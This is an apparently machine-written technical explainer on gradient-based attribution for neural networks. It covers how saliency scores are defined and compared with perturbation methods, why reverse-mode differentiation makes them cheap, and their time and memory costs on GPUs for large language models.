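# Gradient-based attribution: how it is computed cheaply on GPUs and what it can explain

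## What gradient attribution measures and what it requires

Gradient-based attribution is a way of explaining one output of a trained machine-learning model. It uses derivatives of the output to give each part of the input a score for how much that part mattered. These parts are called *features*. They can be pixel values or patches of an image, columns of a table or, for a language model, tokens, which are the words and word fragments that software splits text into before the model processes it. A full set of scores, one per feature, is an *attribution*, and an attribution laid over the image or text as a heat map is a *saliency map*. Engineers use these scores to check whether an image classifier responds to the object or the background, and researchers use them to find which words of a prompt pushed a language model toward its answer.

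*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), points out that an input with *d* features has *d* unknown scores but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. It adds that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition that would pick out one set. Each method uses its own definition, and a heat map is hard to read without knowing which.

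### One number to explain

A trained model is a function that takes in features and returns numbers, usually many of them. An image classifier with 1,000 classes returns 1,000 scores, and a language model returns one score for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Attribution requires a single number f(x), because each output has its own derivatives and a feature that raises one output may lower another. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on attribution for language models, notes that the earlier gradient methods it surveys all explain a scalar of this kind, such as one class score or the log-likelihood of one token.

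Gradient attribution usually differentiates a logit, a log-probability or a difference of two logits. A *logit* is the model's raw score for a class or token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits for generating images that a classifier would score highly, because a probability can also rise when the scores of all the other classes fall. They also tried optimising the probability, but the images were less distinct.

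A language model's log-probability for a token is the token's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of that logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all logits. A prompt word that raises every logit by the same amount gets a positive score if the target is the logit and zero if the target is the log-probability. The difference between two logits is a narrower target still. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes contrastive scores of this type, which explain why a model favours one candidate word over another, such as "has" over "have". The effects of words that only signal that a verb comes next largely cancel out, and the remaining scores reflect the choice between singular and plural.

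The target can also be a whole phrase. To compare 239 language models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) added up the log-probabilities of all tokens in each answer option and attributed the sum to the words of the question. It did this for both right and wrong options, since the target need not be the output that the model ranks first.

### Sensitivity and contribution

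The *plain gradient* is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when feature *i* changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Gradient × input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For f = 3a + 0.1b, the output at a = 1 and b = 100 is 13. The gradients are 3 for a and 0.1 for b, and multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 and 10. So the output is most sensitive to a, but most of it comes from b. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradients show that another dollar would grow more in the second investment, while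 the products show that $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first and $10,000 from the second.

Gradients also depend on the units of the inputs. If b in the first example counts hundreds instead of ones, its value becomes 1 and its gradient becomes 10, though the model hasn't changed. The product of the two is 10 either way. Pixels share a scale, so their gradients are at least comparable with one another, but in a table that mixes ages in years with incomes in dollars, the gradients aren't directly comparable.

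Gradient × input implicitly compares each feature with zero, treating zero as the feature being absent. The reference input used for this comparison is called the *baseline*, and it doesn't have to be zero. If 90 is a typical value of b, for example, we could use a baseline of a = 0 and b = 90. The scores then become 3 · (1 − 0) = 3 and 0.1 · (100 − 90) = 1, so a again scores higher than b. In images, zero usually means black, and a pixel stored as zero gets a score of zero under gradient × input, however much the model depends on that pixel being dark.

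A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so gradient × input splits the output exactly among the inputs, apart from any constant term. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the gradient gives a linear approximation around one input, and gradient × input extends that approximation all the way to zero. For example, f = ab outputs 10 at a = 2 and b = 5, but gradient × input assigns 10 to each input, for a total of 20. One response is integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

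In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) interpreted the sign of each derivative as the direction in which the prediction moves when the feature increases, and its size as the amount of influence. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the size, so their maps can show where a change would matter but cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues excluded absolute-value maps from their comparison for this reason.

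### Weights, derivatives and continuous inputs

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights and the intermediate values of the forward pass. The backward pass uses both to apply the chain rule from output back to input. A customer who only receives text from a commercial model has neither, though the company that runs the model has both. For this reason, all 239 models in the *ABLE* study were open-weight. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) tries to extend the idea of a gradient to models that return only text, but such a method has to work from the outputs.

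Every operation between the features and the chosen output must also have a usable derivative. Isolated kinks are fine. For example, the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, has a corner at zero, and software simply assigns a slope there. But a decision tree returns the same value until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere and useless for attribution. A language model's choice of next token is also a step, so researchers usually fix the generated text first and differentiate its log-probability.

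For classifiers that return only a label, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth probability model to imitate the classifier's labels and took that model's gradient. This works where the model imitates the classifier well, but they warn that fitting it in high dimensions needs care.

The last requirement is that a feature can change by a small amount, as pixel brightness can. Tokens don't meet this requirement because no word lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

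### How tokens get a score

A language model first looks up each token's *embedding*, a learned list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. The computation after that is continuous, so attribution methods treat the embedding as the input. *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models, defines the plain gradient as the derivative of an output logit or a loss with respect to each token's embedding. A small step away from an embedding usually lands on a point that belongs to no token, so the gradient describes inputs that the model never receives in ordinary use.

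The result is one derivative per embedding entry, and these must be combined to give one score per token. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to do this, which are the L2 norm (the length of the gradient vector), the sum of its entries, and the dot product of gradient and embedding. They can give very different scores. For a token with the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.5, −1), the norm is about 1.12, the sum is −0.5 and the dot product is 0. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers planted in text classifiers, uses the norm, which measures sensitivity and is never negative. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the dot product, which is gradient × input summed over the embedding's entries and can be positive or negative.

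In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) support the dot product with a derivation. They write the embedding lookup as a vector multiplied by the matrix of all embeddings, where the vector is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's place and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the token's embedding with the gradient at the embedding. They also note that if a word occurs twice, the software must keep a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence, or the two gradients merge.

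Their experiments only partly supported the derivation. They used the scores to link each translated word to a source word and counted errors against a reference alignment. On German and English, with both translation directions combined, the dot product gave an error rate of 26.8% on a convolutional network, against 35.3% for the mean absolute gradient. On a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the dot product did worse, at 77.4% against 43.7%. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input brought the two nearly level, at 29.0% and 30.3%, so a principled way of reducing the gradient vector to one score evidently does not make up for noise in the gradient.

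### Methods that only query the model

A *model-agnostic method* feeds altered inputs to a model and records the outputs. It doesn't need the model's weights or derivatives, so it also works on decision trees and on models available only through a commercial API.

*Occlusion* is the simplest method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. The top label became "tennis ball", and a ball was still in view. The score for a single feature *i* is f(x) minus f(x with feature *i* at its baseline). The user has to choose the patch, and this choice affects the map. In a test by Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject only when the patches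 were large.

*LIME*, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into contiguous patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and hides random subsets of them. The model scores each altered input. LIME then fits a small linear model that predicts those scores from which pieces were present, giving more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

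*KernelSHAP* is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. For f = ab at a = 2 and b = 5, with a zero baseline, adding the second feature raises the output from 0 to 10 in either order, so each feature gets 5, whereas occlusion gives each 10. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a linear regression on masked inputs recovers these values with the right weights. The weights are largest for masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three gets weight 0.25, and one that keeps two gets 0.125. Absent features take values from background data, whose average serves as the baseline.

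### Early saliency maps

In the teaching chapter *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) suggests that drawing the gradient as a heat map may be too simple an idea to credit to anyone in particular. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues were already using derivatives to make saliency maps in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (1995). They trained a network on 64 brain scans to predict how often people were moving their eyes. They defined the saliency of a point in the scan as the rise in training error after its removal, and approximated that rise with derivatives to avoid retraining the network for each of 34,863 points. The resulting map highlighted the visual cortex, but it described the whole set of scans rather than any single prediction.

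In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain single predictions. In a classic data set of iris flowers, the gradients showed that smaller petals distinguished one species from *Iris versicolor*, while larger petals distinguished another. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have hidden this difference. Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged that work and applied the method to deep image classifiers in 2013. They took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and displayed the result as an image. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) then applied the approach to word embeddings.

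Simonyan and colleagues claimed that their maps were extremely quick to compute, since each takes a single backward pass, and that the bright pixels should mark the object. To test the second claim, they turned the maps into bounding boxes for a 2013 localisation contest and got 46.4% of the images wrong. The winner got 29.9% wrong, but its system, unlike theirs, had learned from object locations. Their result is respectable for a classifier trained only on class labels, but it measures whether the map finds the object, which may differ from what the classifier relied on. Anyone who uses gradient scores has to establish separately how much computation they take and what they show.

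## Getting every feature's gradient from one backward pass

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 features, so its plain gradient contains 150,528 derivatives. *Reverse-mode differentiation*, which neural-network researchers call backpropagation, finds all the derivatives of one output with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model, and that multiple does not grow with the number of features. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) notes that until the 1980s it seemed almost obvious, mistakenly, that finding *n* derivatives would take about *n* times as much work as computing the function itself.

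### A worked example

Take f = (x₁x₂ + x₃)² at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 1. A computer evaluates it in three steps:

- a = x₁x₂ = 6
- b = a + x₃ = 7
- f = b² = 49

These steps are the forward pass. The backward pass goes through them in reverse order and finds how fast f changes with each value along the way:

- Since f = b², f changes by 2b = 14 per unit of b.
- Since b = a + x₃, one more unit of a or x₃ adds one unit to b, so the derivative is 14 for both.
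- Since a = x₁x₂, one more unit of x₁ adds 3 to a, and one more unit of x₂ adds 2. The derivatives are 14 · 3 = 42 for x₁ and 14 · 2 = 28 for x₂.

The gradient is therefore (42, 28, 14). The backward pass uses the values 7, 3 and 2 from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them in memory until then.

If a value feeds into several later steps, the backward pass adds up the contributions to its derivative from each of them. Suppose the function were (x₁x₂ + x₁)² instead. The sum in brackets would be 8, and the derivative of the output with respect to that sum would be 16, so x₁ would receive 16 · 3 = 48 through the product and 16 through the addition, for a total of 64. In a neural network, nearly every value feeds into many later ones, so most derivatives are sums of this kind.

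### Three routes to the same gradient

*Finite differences* need only the function's outputs. We run the function once at the input, then once more for each feature with that feature shifted slightly, and divide each change in output by the shift. With a shift of 0.01, the estimate for x₁ is (7.03² − 49) / 0.01 = 42.09, and the estimates for x₂ and x₃ are 28.04 and 14.01. This method takes *n* + 1 runs for *n* features, or four runs here.

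The estimates are slightly off because the function curves between the two points. A smaller shift reduces this error but makes rounding errors worse. If the computer rounds outputs to four significant digits, a shift of 0.001 gives 40 for x₁, and a shift of 0.0001 gives 0, because 49.0042 rounds to 49.00. Shifting each feature in both directions is more accurate but takes 2*n* runs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) recommends finite differences mainly for black-box functions with few inputs and for checking that gradient code is correct. The check is also useful for attribution, where comparing a handful of features is often enough to expose a mistake.

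*Forward mode* applies the chain rule in the same order as the forward pass. Alongside each value, the computer calculates that value's derivative with respect to one chosen input. The first sweep, for x₁, gives derivatives of 3 for a, 3 for b and 2 · 7 · 3 = 42 for f. A second sweep gives 2, 2 and 28 for x₂, and a third gives 0, 1 and 14 for x₃. The results are exact, but *n* features require *n* sweeps.

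One forward sweep can also follow several inputs at once, but it then returns only a weighted sum of their derivatives. For example, raising x₁ and x₃ while lowering x₂ at the same rate gives 42 − 28 + 14 = 28. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) estimates the whole gradient by running one forward sweep along a random direction and multiplying that direction by the result. For the direction (1, −1, 1), the estimate is (28, −28, 28). The paper proves that such estimates average out to the true gradient, and it reports training networks this way, in some cases up to twice as fast as with backpropagation. Training can average out the noise over many steps, but an attribution explains one output at one input, so a single estimate is a poor basis for it. In this example, x₂ gets the wrong sign, and all three features get scores of the same size.

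*Reverse mode* applies the same chain rule starting from the output, as in the worked example, and a single backward sweep gives all three derivatives.

| Route | Work for *n* features | Result at (2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, shift of 0.01 | *n* + 1 runs | 42.09, 28.04, 14.01 |
| Forward mode | *n* sweeps | 42, 28, 14 |
| Reverse mode | one forward and one backward pass | 42, 28, 14 |

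Reverse mode saves work by reusing intermediate derivatives. All three forward-mode sweeps end by multiplying by 2 · 7, but the backward pass computes this 14 once and uses it for every feature. In a deep network, the shared part is almost the entire computation, because every pixel affects the class score through the same later layers. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2019) describes reverse mode as a form of dynamic programming, a technique that solves each subproblem once and stores the answer.

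Gasnikov and colleagues illustrate the saving with the product of *n* numbers. The derivative with respect to each number is the product of all the others. For 1,000 numbers, computing these products separately takes 998 multiplications each, or 998,000 in total. Reverse mode takes about 2,000, because each of the 999 multiplications in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass. A programmer could save about as much by storing partial products from the left and from the right, but with reverse mode the saving is automatic.

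### The cheap gradient principle

We can think of a program as a graph, with an arrow from each value to every operation that uses it. The backward pass crosses each arrow once, and each crossing takes one multiplication by a local derivative and at most one addition. Since an operation such as + or × has only two arguments, the number of arrows is at most twice the number of operations. So the work of the backward pass is proportional to the work of the forward pass, no matter how many of the values are inputs. A larger image takes longer to explain only because the model takes longer to run on it.

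This result is known as the *cheap gradient principle*, and the Baur–Strassen theorem of 1983 makes it precise. Kakade and Lee state the theorem for a function built from additions and multiplications that each take one unit of time. Computing the function together with all its partial derivatives then takes at most five times as long as computing the function alone. In the worked example, the forward pass takes three operations and the backward pass takes three more (one to double 7 and two to multiply by 3 and by 2), so the total is only twice that of the function alone. Some texts give the constant as 3, as Baur and Strassen's own paper does. Gasnikov and colleagues explain that 3 and 5 aren't comparable, because the original count leaves out additions and multiplications by constants.

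Neural networks also use exponentials, logarithms, division and functions with kinks, such as ReLU. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, extended the principle to programs that contain these operations. Their bound depends on a ratio for each operation:

(cost of its value and derivatives + 2 × number of arguments × cost of one addition or multiplication) ÷ cost of its value

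The constant for a program is the largest of these ratios. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition for each arrow. If every basic operation takes one unit of work, a multiplication has a ratio of (1 + 2 · 2) / 1 = 5, since its local derivatives are its two arguments and need no extra work. An exponential has one argument and is its own derivative, so its ratio is 3. A logarithm needs one more operation for the derivative 1/x, so its ratio is 4. No operation listed for ReLU networks has a ratio above 5, so the bound is again five times the work of computing the function.

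Unlike their matching formula for forward mode, this formula does not include the number of features. In forward mode, the ratio for a multiplication is 1 + 3*n*, or 451,585 for the photograph.

These figures count arithmetic operations, but running time also depends on moving data. Baydin and colleagues report that forward mode typically takes 1 to 3 times as long as evaluating the function, and reverse mode 5 to 10 times, though they stress that both vary widely between programs. A forward-mode sweep is therefore faster than a reverse-mode sweep, and reverse mode is faster overall only because it needs so few sweeps.

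### Derivatives at kinks

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, where software usually assigns a slope of 0. This is harmless for a single ReLU, since 0 is the slope on one side, but it can give a wrong gradient when functions with kinks are combined.

Kakade and Lee give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has a slope of 1. At x = 0, TensorFlow and PyTorch both returned 0, because they set ReLU's slope at zero to 0. For 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which also equals x, they returned 10. Choosing a different slope for ReLU at zero doesn't solve the problem. A slope of 1/2 would fix both examples, but ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x, would then get 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. To get 1 for that function, ReLU's slope at zero would have to be about 0.618.

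So at a kink, the result can depend on how the program is written as well as on the function it computes. Bolte and colleagues describe the software's output as an element of a *conservative gradient*, which follows the chain rule even at kinks and equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere (the exceptions have zero volume in the space of inputs). They also proved that deciding whether a ReLU program lacks a derivative at a particular input is NP-hard, so an attribution tool has no practical general way to warn its user that the derivative doesn't exist there.

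Kakade and Lee's procedure gives a correct answer if the library's functions meet certain conditions on how their branches are coded. It picks a random direction and, at every kink, uses the slope on the side that direction leads to. In the first example, moving to the right gives ReLU(x) a slope of 1 and ReLU(−x) a slope of 0, for a correct total of 1. They proved that the procedure takes at most six times as long as evaluating the function.

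ReLU's undefined derivative at zero matters little for most attributions, because an ordinary photograph seldom makes a unit's input exactly zero. But in a ReLU network without bias terms, an all-black image makes every unit's input zero, and under the usual convention of setting the derivative there to zero, every pixel gets a gradient of zero. A black image is a common baseline, so it is worth checking for this before interpreting a gradient computed there.

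### What attribution needs from the backward pass

A neural network does most of its arithmetic in large matrix products, so we can estimate the cost of an attribution by counting them. A *dense layer* multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to get z = Wx. *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on training large models, sets out the two products that follow in the backward pass. If ∇z is the gradient that arrives at the layer's output, then:

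- Wᵀ∇z is the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which goes on to the layer before.
- ∇z xᵀ is the gradient with respect to the weights, which training uses to update them.

All three products take the same number of operations. For a layer with *n* weights, *TESSERA v2* (2026) counts 2*n* operations per token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition for each weight), 2*n* for the input gradient and 2*n* for the weight gradient. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each takes about 34 million operations per token.

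Attribution needs the gradient with respect to every layer's input, because the chain rule passes through all the layers to reach the features. The weight gradients can be skipped, since the model isn't being updated. Attribution through dense layers therefore takes 4*n* operations per token, or about two forward passes, while a training step takes 6*n*, or about three. Blondel and Roulet point out that training typically discards the gradient at the features, which is the one attribution uses.

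Leaving out the weight gradients doesn't affect the rest of the calculation, because no other layer's gradient depends on them. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) use this to speed up training in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*. They separate the weight gradients from the rest of the backward pass and postpone them until a GPU would otherwise be idle. Their method ran up to 23% faster than a standard schedule that used a similar amount of memory.

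By many estimates, the backward pass alone takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses this figure for language models, and *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) derives it for the convolutional layers of image models. Both include the weight gradients, which attribution doesn't need, so a backward pass for attribution should take roughly as much computation as the forward pass. However, PyTorch's standard backward call also computes weight gradients unless the user freezes the weights or requests only the gradient at the input.

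LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead, also avoids computing nearly all of the weight gradients. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, citing work by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. This agrees with the ratio of 4*n* to 6*n*.

### How attention changes the count

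The saving is smaller in attention layers, which let tokens in a language model affect one another. An attention layer first uses dense layers to compute a query, a key and a value vector for every token, and the count above applies to this step. It then multiplies queries by keys to get a table of attention weights, one for each pair of tokens, and multiplies this table by the values.

The two matrix products between tokens in attention contain no trained weights. Both factors in each product depend on the text, so the backward pass needs a gradient for both. The derivation in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) therefore has four products of equal size in the backward pass, one each for the queries, keys, attention weights and values, compared with two in the forward pass. None of the four is a weight gradient, so attribution cannot skip any of them.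 *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025), which studies training with part of the model frozen, also counts twice as much compute for these products in the backward pass as in the forward pass.

Qi and colleagues give formulas that combine both kinds of product. For a text of *s* tokens and a model whose internal vectors have *h* entries, each layer takes the following number of operations per token:

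- forward pass: h(24h + 4s)
- input gradients: h(24h + 8s)
- weight gradients: 24h²

Adding the first two and dividing by the forward pass gives the compute for an attribution, measured in forward passes: (48h + 12s) / (24h + 4s). For a model with h = 4,096, this is 2.04 for a text of 1,024 tokens, 2.5 for 24,576 tokens and 2.84 for 131,072 tokens. Training takes the compute of 3 forward passes at every length, so attribution saves little compared with training on very long texts. The formulas count only matrix products and assume that each token attends to the whole text. Models that restrict attention to nearby tokens in some layers should stay closer to 2.

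### One output per backward pass

A backward pass starts from a single number, so if a model has *k* outputs and we want a separate attribution for each, we need *k* backward passes. Suppose the worked example had a second output, g = x₁x₃, with the gradient (1, 0, 2). A backward pass from f + g would return (43, 28, 16), and we couldn't tell from that sum which part came from f and which from g.

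A backward pass can start from any weighted sum of outputs, however, and we often want the gradient of such a sum. The difference between two logits takes one pass, and so does the total log-probability of a multi-token answer. But a separate heat map for each token of a 200-token answer takes 200 passes. Blondel and Roulet note that the forward pass only has to run once, because every backward pass can reuse its stored values. On a short text, the 200 maps therefore take about as much computation as 201 forward passes, rather than 400. A GPU can process several backward passes together as a batch, though this doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

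Each forward-mode sweep instead gives one input's effect on every output. For a model with 10 table columns as inputs and 1,000 outputs, 10 forward-mode sweeps would produce the same derivatives as 1,000 backward passes. Attribution rarely involves so few inputs and so many outputs, because images and texts have many features and the user normally asks about one output.

The limit also applies to second derivatives, which show how one feature's gradient changes with another feature. A gradient has *n* entries, and differentiating each one needs its own pass. In the worked example, differentiating the entry for x₁, which was 42, gives (18, 26, 6). This is one row of the table of second derivatives, and the other two rows take two more passes. Gasnikov and colleagues estimate that the full table takes about *n* times as much computation as the function, so scoring every pair of pixels in the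 photograph would take on the order of 150,000 passes.

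## Running the backward pass on a GPU: time, memory and batching

A GPU is a processor that performs thousands of multiplications at once, and attribution code normally uses it through a library such as PyTorch. During the forward pass, the library records the operations that the backward pass will need. The pseudocode below scores every token of a text for a language model's preference for next token A over next token B:

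```
model.eval()                                # turn off training behaviour
model.requires_grad_(False)                 # freeze the weights
e = embed(token_ids).detach()               # look up the embeddings
e.requires_grad_(True)                      # mark them as needing gradients
logits = model(e)                           # forward pass
target = logits[last, A] - logits[last, B]  # select one number
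g = grad(target, e)                         # backward pass
scores = sum_over_entries(g * e)            # one score per token
```

Freezing the weights takes a single call on the whole model, as PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains. It saves the arithmetic of computing weight gradients, about a third of a training step's total, and the memory to hold them. A weight gradient has one entry per weight, so for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, it would fill 350 GB at two bytes per entry. The first line of the code puts the model in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout (the zeroing of random values during training) and makes batch normalisation use fixed statistics. *Autograd mechanics* points out that evaluation mode doesn't disable gradients.

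PyTorch records an operation only if it depends on something marked as needing a gradient. If the weights are frozen and the input is unmarked, it records nothing and the backward pass fails. According to PyTorch's reference page *Automatic differentiation package* (2016, last updated June 2026), only floating-point and complex numbers can have gradients. Token IDs are integers, so the code marks the embeddings instead. To explain the output in terms of an internal layer, we can mark that layer's values, and PyTorch then records nothing for earlier layers.

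Selecting the target early also saves memory. A table of logits for 2,048 positions and a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens takes 419 MB at four bytes each, while the logits at the last position take 0.2 MB. A program that needs only the last position's logits can apply the output layer to that position alone. PyTorch frees the stored values as the backward pass proceeds, unless the user asks it to keep them for another target.

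Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, measured how much time freezing the parameters saves. On eight texts of 256 tokens, a forward and backward pass through Meta's Llama 3 8B took 1.39 seconds with all gradients and 1.13 seconds with only the gradient at the input. The second time is 81% of the first, compared with the 67% expected from the operation count. For the image classifier ResNet-101, the times were 0.45 and 0.37 seconds, which is nearly the same ratio. The saving is probably smaller than expected because freezing does little to shorten steps other than matrix products, such as normalisation and moving data.

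### Why GPUs suit the backward pass

Like the forward pass, the backward pass consists largely of matrix products, which GPUs have dedicated circuits to compute. Training uses these products too, so engineers have already written fast GPU programs for them, called *kernels*. Attribution can use these kernels unchanged.

The GPU can also process all the tokens of a finished text at once. A language model generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, generating 1,000 tokens for a single user means reading 16 GB a thousand times. Once the text exists, one forward pass over all 1,000 tokens reads the weights once, and the backward pass reads them once more. Explaining one token of a long answer can therefore take less time than generating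 the answer did.

Attention is the part of the model whose backward pass is slowest relative to its forward pass. Writing its table of attention weights to the GPU's main memory takes time and space. FlashAttention, a widely used family of kernels, avoids this by computing the table in small tiles that stay on the chip. The backward pass needs the weights again, so the kernel recomputes them. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues count five matrix products per tile in the backward pass and two in the forward pass. Four of the five are the gradient products counted earlier, and the fifth recomputes the weights.

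The extra product adds little computation for short texts. For the model with *h* = 4,096 in the previous section, it raises the computation for an attribution from 2.04 to 2.06 forward passes at 1,024 tokens, and from 2.84 to 3.26 at 131,072 tokens.

On the newest GPUs, the main limit on the backward pass is traffic to and from the chip's shared memory rather than arithmetic. For a standard tile on NVIDIA's B200, Zadouri and colleagues estimate that the forward pass needs 1,024 clock cycles each for matrix products and exponentials, while the backward pass needs 2,560 for matrix products and 3,328 for shared-memory traffic. If the slowest resource set the pace, the backward pass would take 3.25 times as long as the forward pass, rather than the 2.5 times expected from matrix products alone. FlashAttention-4 reduces this traffic by having pairs of thread blocks share data. In *Efficient FlashAttention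 on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) made the backward pass about 10% faster than FlashAttention-4's when every token attends to the whole text, and 8% faster when each token attends only to earlier ones.

### What has to stay in memory

Memory is usually a tighter limit than time. The forward pass stores values called *activations* for the backward pass, and these accumulate layer by layer until the backward pass begins.

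The backward pass needs different activations for different operations. In a dense layer, only the weight gradient depends on the layer's input, so that input doesn't need to be stored if the weights are frozen. For a nonlinear function such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the backward pass needs the input because the function's slope depends on it. For the products between tokens in attention, it needs both factors.

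Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, list the activations that training stores in each layer of a GPT-style model. For *b* texts of *s* tokens, internal vectors of *h* entries and *a* attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation), the total is sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes at 16-bit precision. Freezing the weights and turning off dropout removes about half of the first term and more than half of the second:

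| Activations in one layer | Training | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to dense layers | 14 | 0 |
| Queries, keys and values | 6 | 6 |
| Input to GELU | 8 | 8 |
| Inputs to the two normalisation steps | 4 | 4 |
| Dropout masks outside attention | 2 | 0 |
| Attention tables | 5as/h | 2as/h |

The numbers are in units of sbh bytes, so attribution needs sbh(18 + 2as/h) bytes. FlashAttention also removes the attention tables and instead keeps the attention output, which adds 2sbh bytes, and a few small statistics. The total is about 20sbh bytes.

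GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 heads and *h* = 12,288. For one text of 2,048 tokens, sbh is 25.2 million, and 5as/h is 80. Training therefore stores 114 · 25.2 million bytes, or 2.87 GB, per layer. The table below gives totals for all 96 layers, with a second column for a hypothetical version that accepts texts 16 times as long.

| Setting | 2,048 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training, all activations | 275 GB | 50,800 GB |
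| Attribution, frozen weights | 121 GB | 20,500 GB |
| Attribution with FlashAttention | 48 GB | 773 GB |
| The same with checkpointing | 5 GB | 85 GB |

The weights take 350 GB, so anyone with enough GPUs to run such a model probably also has room for the activations from a short text. On long texts, the activations take more memory than the weights, and without FlashAttention they grow with the square of the text's length.

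*Checkpointing* (the last row of the table) stores only the input to each layer, which takes 2sbh bytes per layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forward again to rebuild its activations, uses them and discards them. At 2,048 tokens, the stored inputs take 4.8 GB and the layer being rebuilt takes another 0.5 GB.

Checkpointing adds a second forward pass. For one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, Korthikanti and colleagues measured 7.7 milliseconds for the forward pass and 11.9 for the backward pass. With checkpointing, the backward pass took 19.5 milliseconds, so the two passes together took 39% longer. The relative slowdown should be larger for attribution. Checkpointing increases the computation for training from the equivalent of three forward passes to four, or by a third, but increases it for attribution on a short text from two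 to three, or by half.

Checkpointing adds less computation if it recomputes only the values that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues did this for the attention tables, which for GPT-3 saved 70% of the activation memory and added 2.7% to the arithmetic. FlashAttention does much the same inside its kernel, so a program that already uses it gains less from checkpointing attention separately.

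Whether freezing the weights saves memory also depends on the library. Bhatia and Dangel found that PyTorch 2.2.1 already discarded the inputs of dense layers with frozen weights, which helps language models. It kept the inputs of convolutions and of batch normalisation in evaluation mode, although the backward pass needs neither. ResNet-101 used 7.83 GiB whether they computed all gradients or only the input gradient.

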